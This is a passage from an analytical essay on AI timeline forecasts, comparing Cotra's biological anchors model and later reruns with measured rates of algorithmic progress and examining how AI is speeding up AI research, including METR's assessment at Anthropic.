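|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software that makes fuller use of the chips | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |
| Total | 600 |

Only better algorithms and data reduce the number of FLOP required. On these figures, they cut required compute 40-fold, halving it about every 16 months rather than every nine. The breakdown is a rough guess. Gundlach estimates that the price of a FLOP fell about elevenfold between 2019 and 2024 alone, which would mean that everything else contributed less.

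The contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, which holds data and hardware fixed, gives a more detailed record. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that training time fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to three minutes by January 2025, then barely changed until July. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records by March 2026, when the best time was 1.43 minutes.

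The total speed-up was 31-fold in 22 months. Training time halved about every two months until January 2025, but the next halving took about a year. METR's classification of the records helps explain the slowdown. Most of the first 20 applied or adapted published techniques, and contestants originated only one of the ideas. Over the whole contest, imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ones 3 times and newly invented ones 1.6 times. The early rate therefore shows how quickly programmers could apply existing knowledge to a neglected program, and is weak evidence of how quickly researchers discover new methods.

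Some of the inventions were useful elsewhere. Muon, a way of adjusting a network's parameters that first appeared in the contest's third record, was later used to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

### Falling prices for the same performance

The price of using AI has fallen even faster than the cost of reproducing GPT-2. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated what it cost to run models on standard benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplied the amount of text each model read and wrote by the lowest price available, so a reasoning model that wrote more counted as more expensive. For models that offered the best value when they appeared, the price of reaching a given score fell about fivefold to twelvefold a year.

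To separate the causes, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition should keep the price of using these models close to the cost of running them, so they attributed the faster fall in prices across all models to shrinking profit margins. They then divided the fall in open-weight prices by the fall in hardware prices, about 30% a year, and attributed the remainder to algorithms, including better data.

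| Benchmark | Total yearly fall | Profit margins | Hardware | Algorithms | 90% interval for algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 1.4 to 7.9 |

The two benchmarks give similar estimates of algorithmic progress, but the result depends on the choice of models. When Gundlach and colleagues used all the open-weight models instead of only the best-value ones, the algorithmic factor fell to 1.9 for mathematics and to 0.85 for science, which would mean that costs for science rose slightly. They reasonably prefer the best-value models, since a sensible buyer would choose those. The total fall in price also varied with performance, from 1.7-fold a year for the lowest science scores to 31-fold for the highest.

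A fall in running costs doesn't show that AGI takes less compute to train. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, which raises its training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes that distillation explains most of the threefold yearly gain: small models improve as the largest models, whose output they are trained on, improve. Both methods lower users' costs by increasing spending on training.

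Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the record score on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the leading models were larger and reasoned for longer. When they held running cost fixed, the best-value models improved only about half as fast on the science benchmark. Higher inference spending explained much less of the improvement in mathematics and programming.

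### Current estimates compared

| What is held fixed | Source | Yearly factor | Halving time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-prediction loss | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 8 months | 1.5 to 64 |
| Loss, data and approximate model size | Gundlach, GPT-2 contest | 1.6 | 18 months | Not given |
| Score on easy benchmarks, small models | *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.6 | 18 months | 1.5 to 1.65 |
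| Capability index | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 4.6 months | 1 to 50 |
| Capability that others have already reached | MIRI | 16 to 60 | 2 to 3 months | 2 to 200 |
| Capability, counting post-training compute | Ho's judgment, Epoch AI | 10 | 3.6 months | 2 to 50 |
| Benchmark score, measured by running cost | Gundlach and colleagues | 3 | 7 months | 1.4 to 7.9 |

The slowest rates come from small models, which had no post-training and miss any gain that grows with scale. The contest also does not allow better data. The narrow range for the small-model experiment covers only the noise in its runs, not the uncertainty about whether its results apply to larger models.

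Rates based on benchmarks are higher because they include gains from post-training and from data chosen for the skills being tested, and leave out the compute used for extra reasoning at inference. The catch-up rate also includes gains from copying.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* averages four such estimates, giving half the weight to running costs and a sixth each to language-model training, image classifiers and the scale-independent part of algorithmic progress. The result is about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The heavy weight on running costs suits the paper's purpose of estimating how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run. Running costs deserve much less weight in a forecast of when the first AGI will arrive.

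The capability index comes closest to what a compute-based forecast needs, because it tracks the most capable models, covers many abilities and excludes distilled models. But its range is too wide to settle the dispute over Cotra's halving times. The lower end, a factor of one, would mean that methods hadn't improved at all, and Cotra assumes faster progress than that even for her slowest anchor.

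## Rerunning the 2020 forecast with measured rates, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2025, several forecasters reran Cotra's model, or a similar one, with newer numbers. Their median dates range from about 2030 to about 2090. Shorter halving times for compute requirements explain less of the shift toward earlier dates than later accounts suggest. The forecasters who got earlier dates also lowered their estimates of how much compute AGI would take before any gains from better methods, and Cotra's limits on the total size of those gains can completely cancel the effect of a shorter halving time.

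### Cotra's revision of August 2022

Cotra's own median date for TAI moved from 2050 to about 2040 within two years. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she put the chance of TAI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The reasons she listed for the change did not include a faster measured halving time.

Her main reason was a lower bar for TAI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because that would soon lead to systems that could do the rest. If people would need ten more years to develop an AI scientist, for example, AI researchers who made the field ten times faster would shorten the wait to one year.

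She also gave more weight to short horizons, and added the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be transformative. She had assumed that a transformative model must learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, and that training it to do so would require long tasks with hours between rounds of feedback. She changed her mind because a system that speeds up AI research mostly needs to write code, which gives developers quick feedback and plenty of examples.

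Both changes lower the starting requirement without making it fall faster. At the 2020 model's combined rate of 1.4 doublings a year, moving from the medium-horizon median to the short-horizon one brings the forecast forward by about eight years. Cotra also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten. She had overlooked a better chip, bulk discounts and fuller use of each chip. Correcting this brings the forecast forward by a little over two years.

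Only one of her changes affected algorithmic progress. She had projected it as a simple trend, but now thought it should depend on how much developers invest in research. If AI products made money, investment would rise and methods would improve faster than the trend. She gave no new halving time. One commenter asked whether she still assumed a halving time of about two and a half years, when newer data suggested one year.

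DeepMind's 2022 scaling law pushed Cotra's forecast toward later dates, even though it showed developers how to train better models with the same compute. Her report had assumed that the data a model needs grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, but DeepMind found that it should grow in direct proportion. Because Cotra fixed the size of the network by analogy with the brain, more data meant more compute. A commenter objected that learning to train models with less compute could hardly delay AGI. The commenter was right about required compute, which a new method can't raise because the old one is still available. Cotra's estimate of it rose because her anchor didn't allow for a smaller network.

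### Hobbhahn's version

Later in 2022 Hobbhahn entered his own numbers in Cotra's model and got a median of 2036. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* uses a halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years (16 to 19 months), compared with Cotra's two to three and a half years. Hobbhahn's range is close to Hernandez and Brown's original figure, which Cotra had adjusted.

Hobbhahn's lower estimate of how much computation the model does per second probably mattered more than his shorter halving time. Cotra's median model did ten times as much computation per second as the brain, and Hobbhahn's did about a third as much as the brain. He argued that human brains have to learn from little data and can't learn in parallel, so they may be larger than an artificial network would need to be. In Cotra's formula, training compute grows as the model's computation per second to the power 1.8,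 because a network that does more computation also needs more data. Lowering computation per second about thirtyfold therefore reduces the training requirement about 500-fold, which brings the forecast forward by more than six years at 1.4 doublings a year. In the simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, the shorter halving time brings it forward by three years at most.

Hobbhahn had criticized Cotra for using single values for rates that nobody knew precisely. His version still used single values, so he widened the forecast by hand. His personal distribution for TAI had a median of 2041, with a 10% chance of arrival by about 2028 and a 25% chance of arrival after 2058. By December 2023 his median for AGI was 2030 or earlier. His only argument for later dates had been that hardware was improving more slowly than Cotra assumed. He had withdrawn it because he had measured progress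 on a number format that AI developers had largely stopped using.

### The superforecasters' inputs

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Some questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the institute and Hadshar put the answers to those questions into Cotra's spreadsheet.

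| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time of required compute | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of spending after that | About 2.5 years | 8.4 years |

The superforecasters expected faster improvement in methods than Cotra did, but their inputs gave a median date of about 2090. Their spending assumptions made the most difference. On their numbers, available compute doubles only every two years and nine months.

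Cotra's limits on how far better methods can reduce the compute requirement probably also kept the faster halving time from having much effect. With these inputs, the simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor gives 2080 if the limit is a thousandfold reduction, and 2052 if there is no limit. The limit is reached in 2036, and after that only slow hardware progress and spending growth close the rest of the gap. Hadshar reports that the model's results barely changed when the analysts lengthened the superforecasters' halving time, as one would expect if the limit matters more than the rate.

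The superforecasters' spending forecast soon proved far too low. According to a comment by the *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* author, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $400 million on training GPT-4.5, which came out in early 2025. That is more than ten times the superforecasters' $35 million, and their trend would not have reached even $300 million until 2050. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was too high by a factor of two and a half.

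These results don't represent what the superforecasters believed about AI. The superforecasters answered a question about ImageNet, not AGI, and in a later survey they gave TAI a 3.75% chance by 2070, whereas Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. Nobody asked them how much compute TAI would take with 2020 methods. Kokotajlo considered that compute requirement by far the most important input, and said that changing it alone to a value he thought reasonable gave a median of about 2030. Another commenter replied that his date would be notably later with the superforecasters' nearly flat spending.

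### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson, who also led the study of gains made after pretraining, rebuilt the forecast around the effects of AI on research. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, he asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the second would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first.

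Like Cotra's report, Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* assumes that capabilities rise continuously with training compute and better algorithms. But it replaces Cotra's fixed trends for hardware and software with a model in which progress depends on research. Each doubling of the people and computing devoted to software research produces 1.25 doublings in efficiency. Once AI can do some of this research, it adds to the effort, and the compute requirement falls faster. According to Astral Codex Ten, this feedback moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

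Davidson assumed that full automation would take 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, about 30 times Cotra's medium-horizon median with 2020 algorithms. Until AI starts contributing to research, algorithms in his model improve by only about 30% a year, which halves the compute required every 32 months. Progress then speeds up, which is why his model gives an earlier date than Cotra's. Measurements from the early 2020s can test the model's starting rates but not this later feedback from AI to research.

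### Crox's comparison with measured rates

In 2025 John Crox replaced Davidson's rates with measurements by Epoch AI. Scott Alexander made the comparison better known in a February 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, where he used it to explain why Cotra's and Davidson's dates now looked too late. The numbers in the table are yearly factors, and the expected growth of physical compute follows from the other two numbers in its column.

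| | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Effective compute grew by 3.4 doublings a year, compared with the 1.8 implied by the models. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the difference and physical compute for the rest. Crox's own post, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, gives slightly different totals, about 12-fold a year against 2.5-fold, and describes the difference as scaling five times faster. But a forecast depends on the number of doublings a year, and in doublings the post's totals show growth a little under three times as fast.

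The threefold figure for algorithms is Ho and colleagues' estimate for text prediction, and Epoch AI still used it in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

Putting Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model brings the date forward only to late 2034, according to Crox's post. Crox got 2030 by also lowering the compute requirement, so the post doesn't quite support Alexander's claim that the model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers.

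| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The last date assumes that growth continues at the measured rates. Crox doubted that it would, since by about 2030 the largest developers would have to spend close to $1 trillion on data centers for each new generation of models. Crox's scenarios vary the assumptions about the slowdown and the compute requirement, and give dates from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030. In the 2026 scenario, AI could do every economic task by the end of that year, but this had not happened by early December.

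Lowering the compute requirement moves the forecast date earlier than correcting both growth rates does, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Crox estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and that developers had trained the best of them with about 10^27 effective FLOP. Davidson had guessed that going from 1% to 100% would take a millionfold increase in effective FLOP. Starting from 2.5%, Crox calculated that full automation would take about 2 × 10^32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, or 1/5,000 of Davidson's figure.

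The 2.5% estimate is mostly judgment. The best evidence for it was a METR test in which AI systems did about as well on research engineering problems as people did in four hours. The result shows the systems could do useful work, but it can't be converted into a percentage of all research tasks. Crox acknowledged that the estimate was hard to ground in data and that a true figure of 0.25% or 15% would move the date substantially.

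Still, this is a better way to set the requirement than starting from the brain, because it begins with what existing systems can do and forecasters can check it as new ones appear. In Crox's central scenario, AI can do 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, at least 20% by the end of 2026 and half by the end of 2027. The method also draws on biology, since Davidson based the millionfold gap partly on how animals' behavior varies with brain size.

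### Correcting only the algorithmic rate

Alexander thinks correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. We can test this with the simplified calculation for her medium-horizon anchor, using the same starting values as before. The dates below assume no limit on the total gain from better methods.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Basis | If compute grows 1.9-fold a year, as Cotra assumed | If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as measured |
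|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | Cotra's fastest anchors | 2042 | 2035 |
| 1.5-fold | Gains over early transformers, from Gundlach and colleagues | 2041 | 2035 |
| 1.7-fold | Hernandez and Brown's 16 months | 2039 | 2034 |
| 3-fold | Text prediction | 2032 | 2030 |
| 6-fold | Capability index | 2029 | 2028 |

If required compute falls threefold each year, the date moves from 2042 to 2032, so Alexander is right that this one correction could have been enough, but only if the forecaster also removes Cotra's thousandfold limit on the total fall. If the limit stays, every date in the third column becomes 2043. Cotra therefore needed different values for both the rate and the limit to get a date near 2030.

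Her decision to lengthen Hernandez and Brown's figure caused much less of the error. Using their 16 months unaltered would have made the date three years earlier without the limit and no earlier with it. Most of the error came from the difference between 16 months and the seven or eight months that researchers later measured for language models. Alexander attributes this difference to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target, and says measured progress can be ten times faster on hard ones. In Erdil and Besiroglu's study, progress is that much faster only on the very hardest target.

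The threefold rate may also be the wrong correction, because it includes some of the transformer's advantage, which Cotra had already counted. With the 1.5-fold rate measured against early transformers, correcting the algorithmic rate moves the date by only one year, and the growth of physical compute accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the forecast. The true rate is probably faster than 1.5-fold. At Cotra's growth in compute, the table puts the crossing anywhere from 2029 to 2041, depending on which measured rate the forecaster uses.

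The dates in the last column can't all be right, because developers couldn't afford the training runs that some of them require. At the report's prices, reaching the crossing in 2030 would take a training run costing about $200 billion, and reaching it in 2035 at the same growth rate would take one costing more than $20 trillion. If methods improve slowly, spending growth has to slow long before the crossing, which then comes later than the table shows.

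The table also shows how Hobbhahn's advice to use a distribution of halving times would have helped Cotra. Given how little evidence she had in 2020, any halving time from eight months to three years was defensible. Without the limit, that range puts the medium-horizon crossing between 2033 and 2045. Her published model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the 2026 median, partly because it left out this uncertainty.

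### Whether one number failed or the whole method

Alexander concludes that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project" even when the rest is sound. He credits Cotra with seeing that AI would improve mainly through larger training runs, and that forecasters could express better methods as a multiple of compute. He counts only two sharp changes in AI's trends. Training runs began growing faster in about 2010, which Cotra already knew. In 2024, developers began training models to reason at length, a change he considers too small to explain the error.

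Other forecasts from the time support Alexander. Epoch AI compared Cotra's model with four others, all with medians of 2064 or later and three with medians after 2100. A 2022 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2059. If AGI arrives around 2030, Cotra's model will have been about 20 years too late but still closer than any of these. Comparing a method with its alternatives is a fair way to judge it, as Christiano argued in 2021, but nobody can complete the comparison until AGI arrives. So far Alexander is judging an old forecast against newer ones, including some from November 2026 with dates earlier than 2030.

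He is less convincing on horizon length, because Cotra's horizon is the wait for feedback during training, not the length of the tasks a model can do afterwards. He argues that AI has already moved past tasks that take people seconds, so the short-horizon anchor must be wrong and the medium one is more plausible. Language models got immediate feedback for most of their training, yet by early 2026 they could do tasks that take people several hours. This suggests that skills learned at short horizons carry over to longer tasks, as Cotra thought more likely in 2022. If so, she probably set her starting requirement too high, in addition to getting algorithmic progress wrong.

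Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. In December 2025, while asking whether belief in distant AGI had influenced Open Philanthropy's funding, he called his 2021 critique clearly correct in retrospect. He thought Cotra should have admitted ignorance rather than publish an obviously wrong number. Since the method can give 2030 as easily as 2050, he thought people who use it to argue for early dates had no better justification than she did.

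Kokotajlo defended the model by saying that working with it had changed his intuitions. Another defender said it was a bad way to forecast AGI, but that all the others were worse. These are reasons a forecaster might find the model useful, but they don't give anyone else a reason to trust the result.

A reader of Alexander's essay suggested how social pressure might have produced Cotra's date without any dishonesty. If she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, the reader argued, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. Alexander replied that she had little freedom in choosing that rate because only one suitable study existed. The reader answered that she clearly had freedom elsewhere, because her 2022 update shortened the forecast in about five ways, none of which was a straightforward increase in the algorithmic rate.

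The reader is right about the freedom, but the model isn't empty, because some of its inputs can be measured. Prices and spending on training runs are now known well enough to show that Cotra's spending forecast was much better than the superforecasters'. Researchers can also measure halving times, though less well. Hobbhahn's choice of speed lowered the starting requirement about 500-fold, and Crox lowered it 5,000-fold, but neither of them observed how much compute AGI takes. Yudkowsky's criticism is strongest against this input, and changing it moved the forecast date at least as much as the measured rates did.

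### How Yudkowsky's own predictions have done

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that Cotra's forecast was too late, and most forecasters now agree. This supports his argument only to a limited extent because, as he had conceded, the argument by itself gives no reason to expect AGI sooner. In 2025 he explained that he had said whether the forecast was too early or too late only because people asked him.

His more specific guesses did worse. He guessed that a brain-sized GPT model would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Nobody has trained a network that large, so that exact guess is untested, but developers have taken transformers far beyond GPT-3 with much smaller networks. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, he guessed that scaling it up would not produce AGI by itself and that AGI would take surprisingly long. Scaling by itself is also untested, because developers have since added reasoning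 and other training.

He was also wrong to doubt mixture-of-experts. But some of the measured savings from it are large enough to support his other claim, that a single change within deep learning could reduce compute requirements faster than Cotra's halving times imply.

He has mostly declined to give dates. In 2017, however, he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. In 2022 he wrote that children conceived that month might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, which one commenter took to imply a median of about late 2028. The commenter thought it was not obvious that Cotra's 2050 had held up worse than these dates. If AGI arrives around 2030, his dates will look much better than Cotra's, but they came from his intuitions about AI, and he has published no calculation that anyone could rerun with measured rates.

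## What drives algorithmic progress, and whether its rate can hold

The measured halving times come from years in which AI companies hired quickly and ran ever larger experiments. Forecasters can extrapolate these halving times only if research effort keeps growing at the same rate, or if something else compensates for slower growth. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Nobody knows whether that pace will rise, hold or fall, but a standard economic model of research shows what each outcome would require.

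### The research production function

A production function is an equation that relates the output of an activity to its inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one for AI research:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

A is algorithmic efficiency, so doubling A halves the required compute. K is the compute that researchers use for experiments, L is their labor, and F combines the two into total research effort. θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work, since two teams working at once may make the same discovery. The exponent φ sets how past progress affects future progress. If φ is less than 1, each doubling of efficiency takes more effort than the one before.

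In that case, a constant research effort produces slower and slower progress. For required compute to halve at regular intervals, effort has to keep doubling at regular intervals too. If effort doubles n times a year, efficiency eventually doubles r × n times a year, where

r = λ / (1 − φ).

Economists call r the returns to research effort. Davidson's 2023 model sets it at 1.25.

For example, suppose λ is 1 and φ is 0, so r is 1. Experiment compute doubles twice a year, labor doubles once a year, and the two matter equally. Research effort then doubles 1.5 times a year, and required compute halves every eight months, as in the 2024 estimate for language models. The table shows how long the next three halvings would take under different changes starting today. The last three rows assume that AI takes over all the research, that better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers,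 and that experiments never run short of compute.

| What happens to research effort | r | First halving | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every 8 months | 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Doubles only every 16 months | 1 | 9 months | 12 months | 14 months |
| Stops growing | 1 | 12 months | 23 months | 46 months |
| Grows in step with efficiency | 0.5 | 12 months | 23 months | 46 months |
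| Grows in step with efficiency | 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Grows in step with efficiency | 2 | 7 months | 5 months | 3 months |

Once AI does the research, progress slows if r is less than 1, because discoveries get harder faster than the number of AI researchers grows. If r is greater than 1, each halving of compute requirements takes less time than the last.

The second row shows what happens if compute starts doubling every two years instead of twice a year while labor keeps growing as before. Slower growth in compute then delays AGI by slowing research as well as by making training runs smaller, as Shulman's 2021 argument implies. With a gap of ten orders of magnitude, a forecaster who kept the halving time at eight months would predict a wait of 17 years, while the production function gives about 26.

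The example also gives a value for k, the number of halvings that Shulman attributes to each doubling of compute. That value is r times the share of research effort that comes from compute, which is one half here. The real value depends on how much research relies on experiments.

### How much compute experiments need

Many important algorithmic innovations took little compute to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the training compute of every experiment in the paper that introduced it. The transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Testing some of these still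 took thousands of chips.

Among the innovations that needed training, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computation per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. One 2024 technique, which trains a model to predict several pieces of text at once, took nearly 10,000 times as much compute as the transformer. Ideas may now need more compute to test, or researchers may be using more because they have larger budgets.

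Barnett also asked which innovations researchers could have developed under strict compute limits. About half would have needed no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and about half no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips. The transformer fits within both limits. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

That conclusion holds only for published experiments. The totals leave out failed ideas and, often, later tests of whether an innovation still helps in large models. They also leave out any research that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully.

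Whitfill and Wu instead studied what AI companies chose to buy, to find out whether labor can replace compute. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies use about σ% more compute per worker. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes and enough labor can make up for scarce compute, but if σ is below 1, they are complements and adding researchers eventually achieves nothing without more compute.

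AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips could keep speeding up their own progress if σ and r are both above 1. If σ is below 1, they would also need φ to be above 1, meaning that discoveries get easier over time. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to produce runaway progress.

The estimates of σ use 27 observations, each covering one company (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek) in one year between 2014 and 2024. One version of the model measures experiment compute in FLOP. The other measures it in near-frontier experiments, so each experiment takes more compute as the largest models grow. Standard errors are in brackets.

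| Data used | σ, counting FLOP | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

In the first version, labor and compute are strong substitutes. In the second, they are close to perfect complements. (A negative σ is impossible in theory, but most of these estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

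The versions give different results because, relative to researchers' wages, the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. As computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' time, companies bought so much more of it that labor's share of research costs fell, which is consistent with the two being substitutes. But training runs grew faster than computation became cheaper, so near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to labor. Since labor's share of costs still fell, companies were spending relatively more on the input whose relative price had risen, as buyers do when inputs are complements.

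Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This especially weakens the second version, because the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run then never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of that version's equation, which helps explain why it seems to fit the data so well. The first version has better data, but its result is less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test, yet changing how they calculated compute prices lowers σ to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold.

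Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn what works in large models from small experiments. Barnett's figures give some support to the first version, since the compute used to develop published innovations grew more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs, which grew about 3.6-fold a year. Scale-dependent gains support the second, because small experiments can miss them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review published in September, also calls the evidence on compute mixed.

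### What METR found at Anthropic

In the production function, labor means human labor until AI can replace it. By 2026 AI was already adding to that labor, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure the effect. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

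The public part of the case rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which mostly covers well-specified tasks with checkable answers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the rates as about 15 points a year before the change and 29 after.

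Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Overall, METR judged that progress had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

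METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. Other causes probably mattered more when the speed-up began in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

Outsiders can't check the reasons for these last judgments. Anthropic could redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative so as not to help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing, and it acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence is weaker without Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump when the model Mythos appeared and no other change in pace.

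A doubling in the growth of the index is not a halving of the halving time, because the index also rises when developers use more training compute. A rough conversion is possible using *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which implies that Epoch AI's index rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e, or 2.7. If AECI has the same scale, 15 points a year corresponds to about tenfold growth in effective compute. Suppose that physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year throughout, and that methods account for the rest:

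| Growth of the index, compared with before October 2025 | Implied halving time |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 months |
| 1.1 times (METR's lowest figure) | 7 months |
| 1.4 times (models from all developers) | 4 months |
| 1.9 times (METR's central figure) | 3 months |
| 2.9 times (METR's highest figure) | 1.5 months |

The first row agrees with the 2024 estimate for language models, which gives some support to the conversion. But the other rows cover only one company and one year, and Anthropic's actual growth in training compute is not public. They also rely on Epoch AI's index, so they share its problems, such as its treatment of longer reasoning, and can't replace a direct measurement of how much the compute needed for a fixed ability has fallen.

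### From faster progress to faster researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that if AI doubles the overall rate of progress, it must speed up the researchers by much more. Training compute contributes part of the progress, and its contribution did not speed up, so gains from methods must have become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses 2 to 3. Cotra had by then joined METR but did not work on the assessment.

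Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, the labor needed to speed up methods through labor alone rises with the square of the speedup, so a two- to threefold speedup takes about four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra therefore estimates that labor would need to increase perhaps tenfold by late 2026, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in one.

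Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain, which fits her estimate. Earlier reports were lower. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent reported about four times as much output with the company's Mythos Preview model. Engineers were adding eight times as much code per day by the second quarter, but Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated that if coding had taken half of researchers' time, eight times as much code would make them about 2.8 times as productive.

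With equal weight on labor and experiment compute, and methods providing half of all progress, these figures can be turned back into an overall speed-up:

| Gain in researchers' productivity | Speed-up in methods | Speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Only the twelvefold figure is large enough to explain a doubling. Such self-reports may well be too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers even a fourfold speedup of everything researchers do, including meetings and thinking, very unlikely. In a separate survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were 1.4 to 2 times, and METR warned that these might also be too high. The match between Cotra's calculation and the staff's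 figure is therefore encouraging but not independent proof.

### Why the AI Futures Project moved its dates

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, uses a model in which AI speeds up progress in methods, as in Davidson's model. It doesn't start from the brain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the group first estimated the effective compute needed to automate coding by extending the trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete. The group later added two other ways to make the estimate, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

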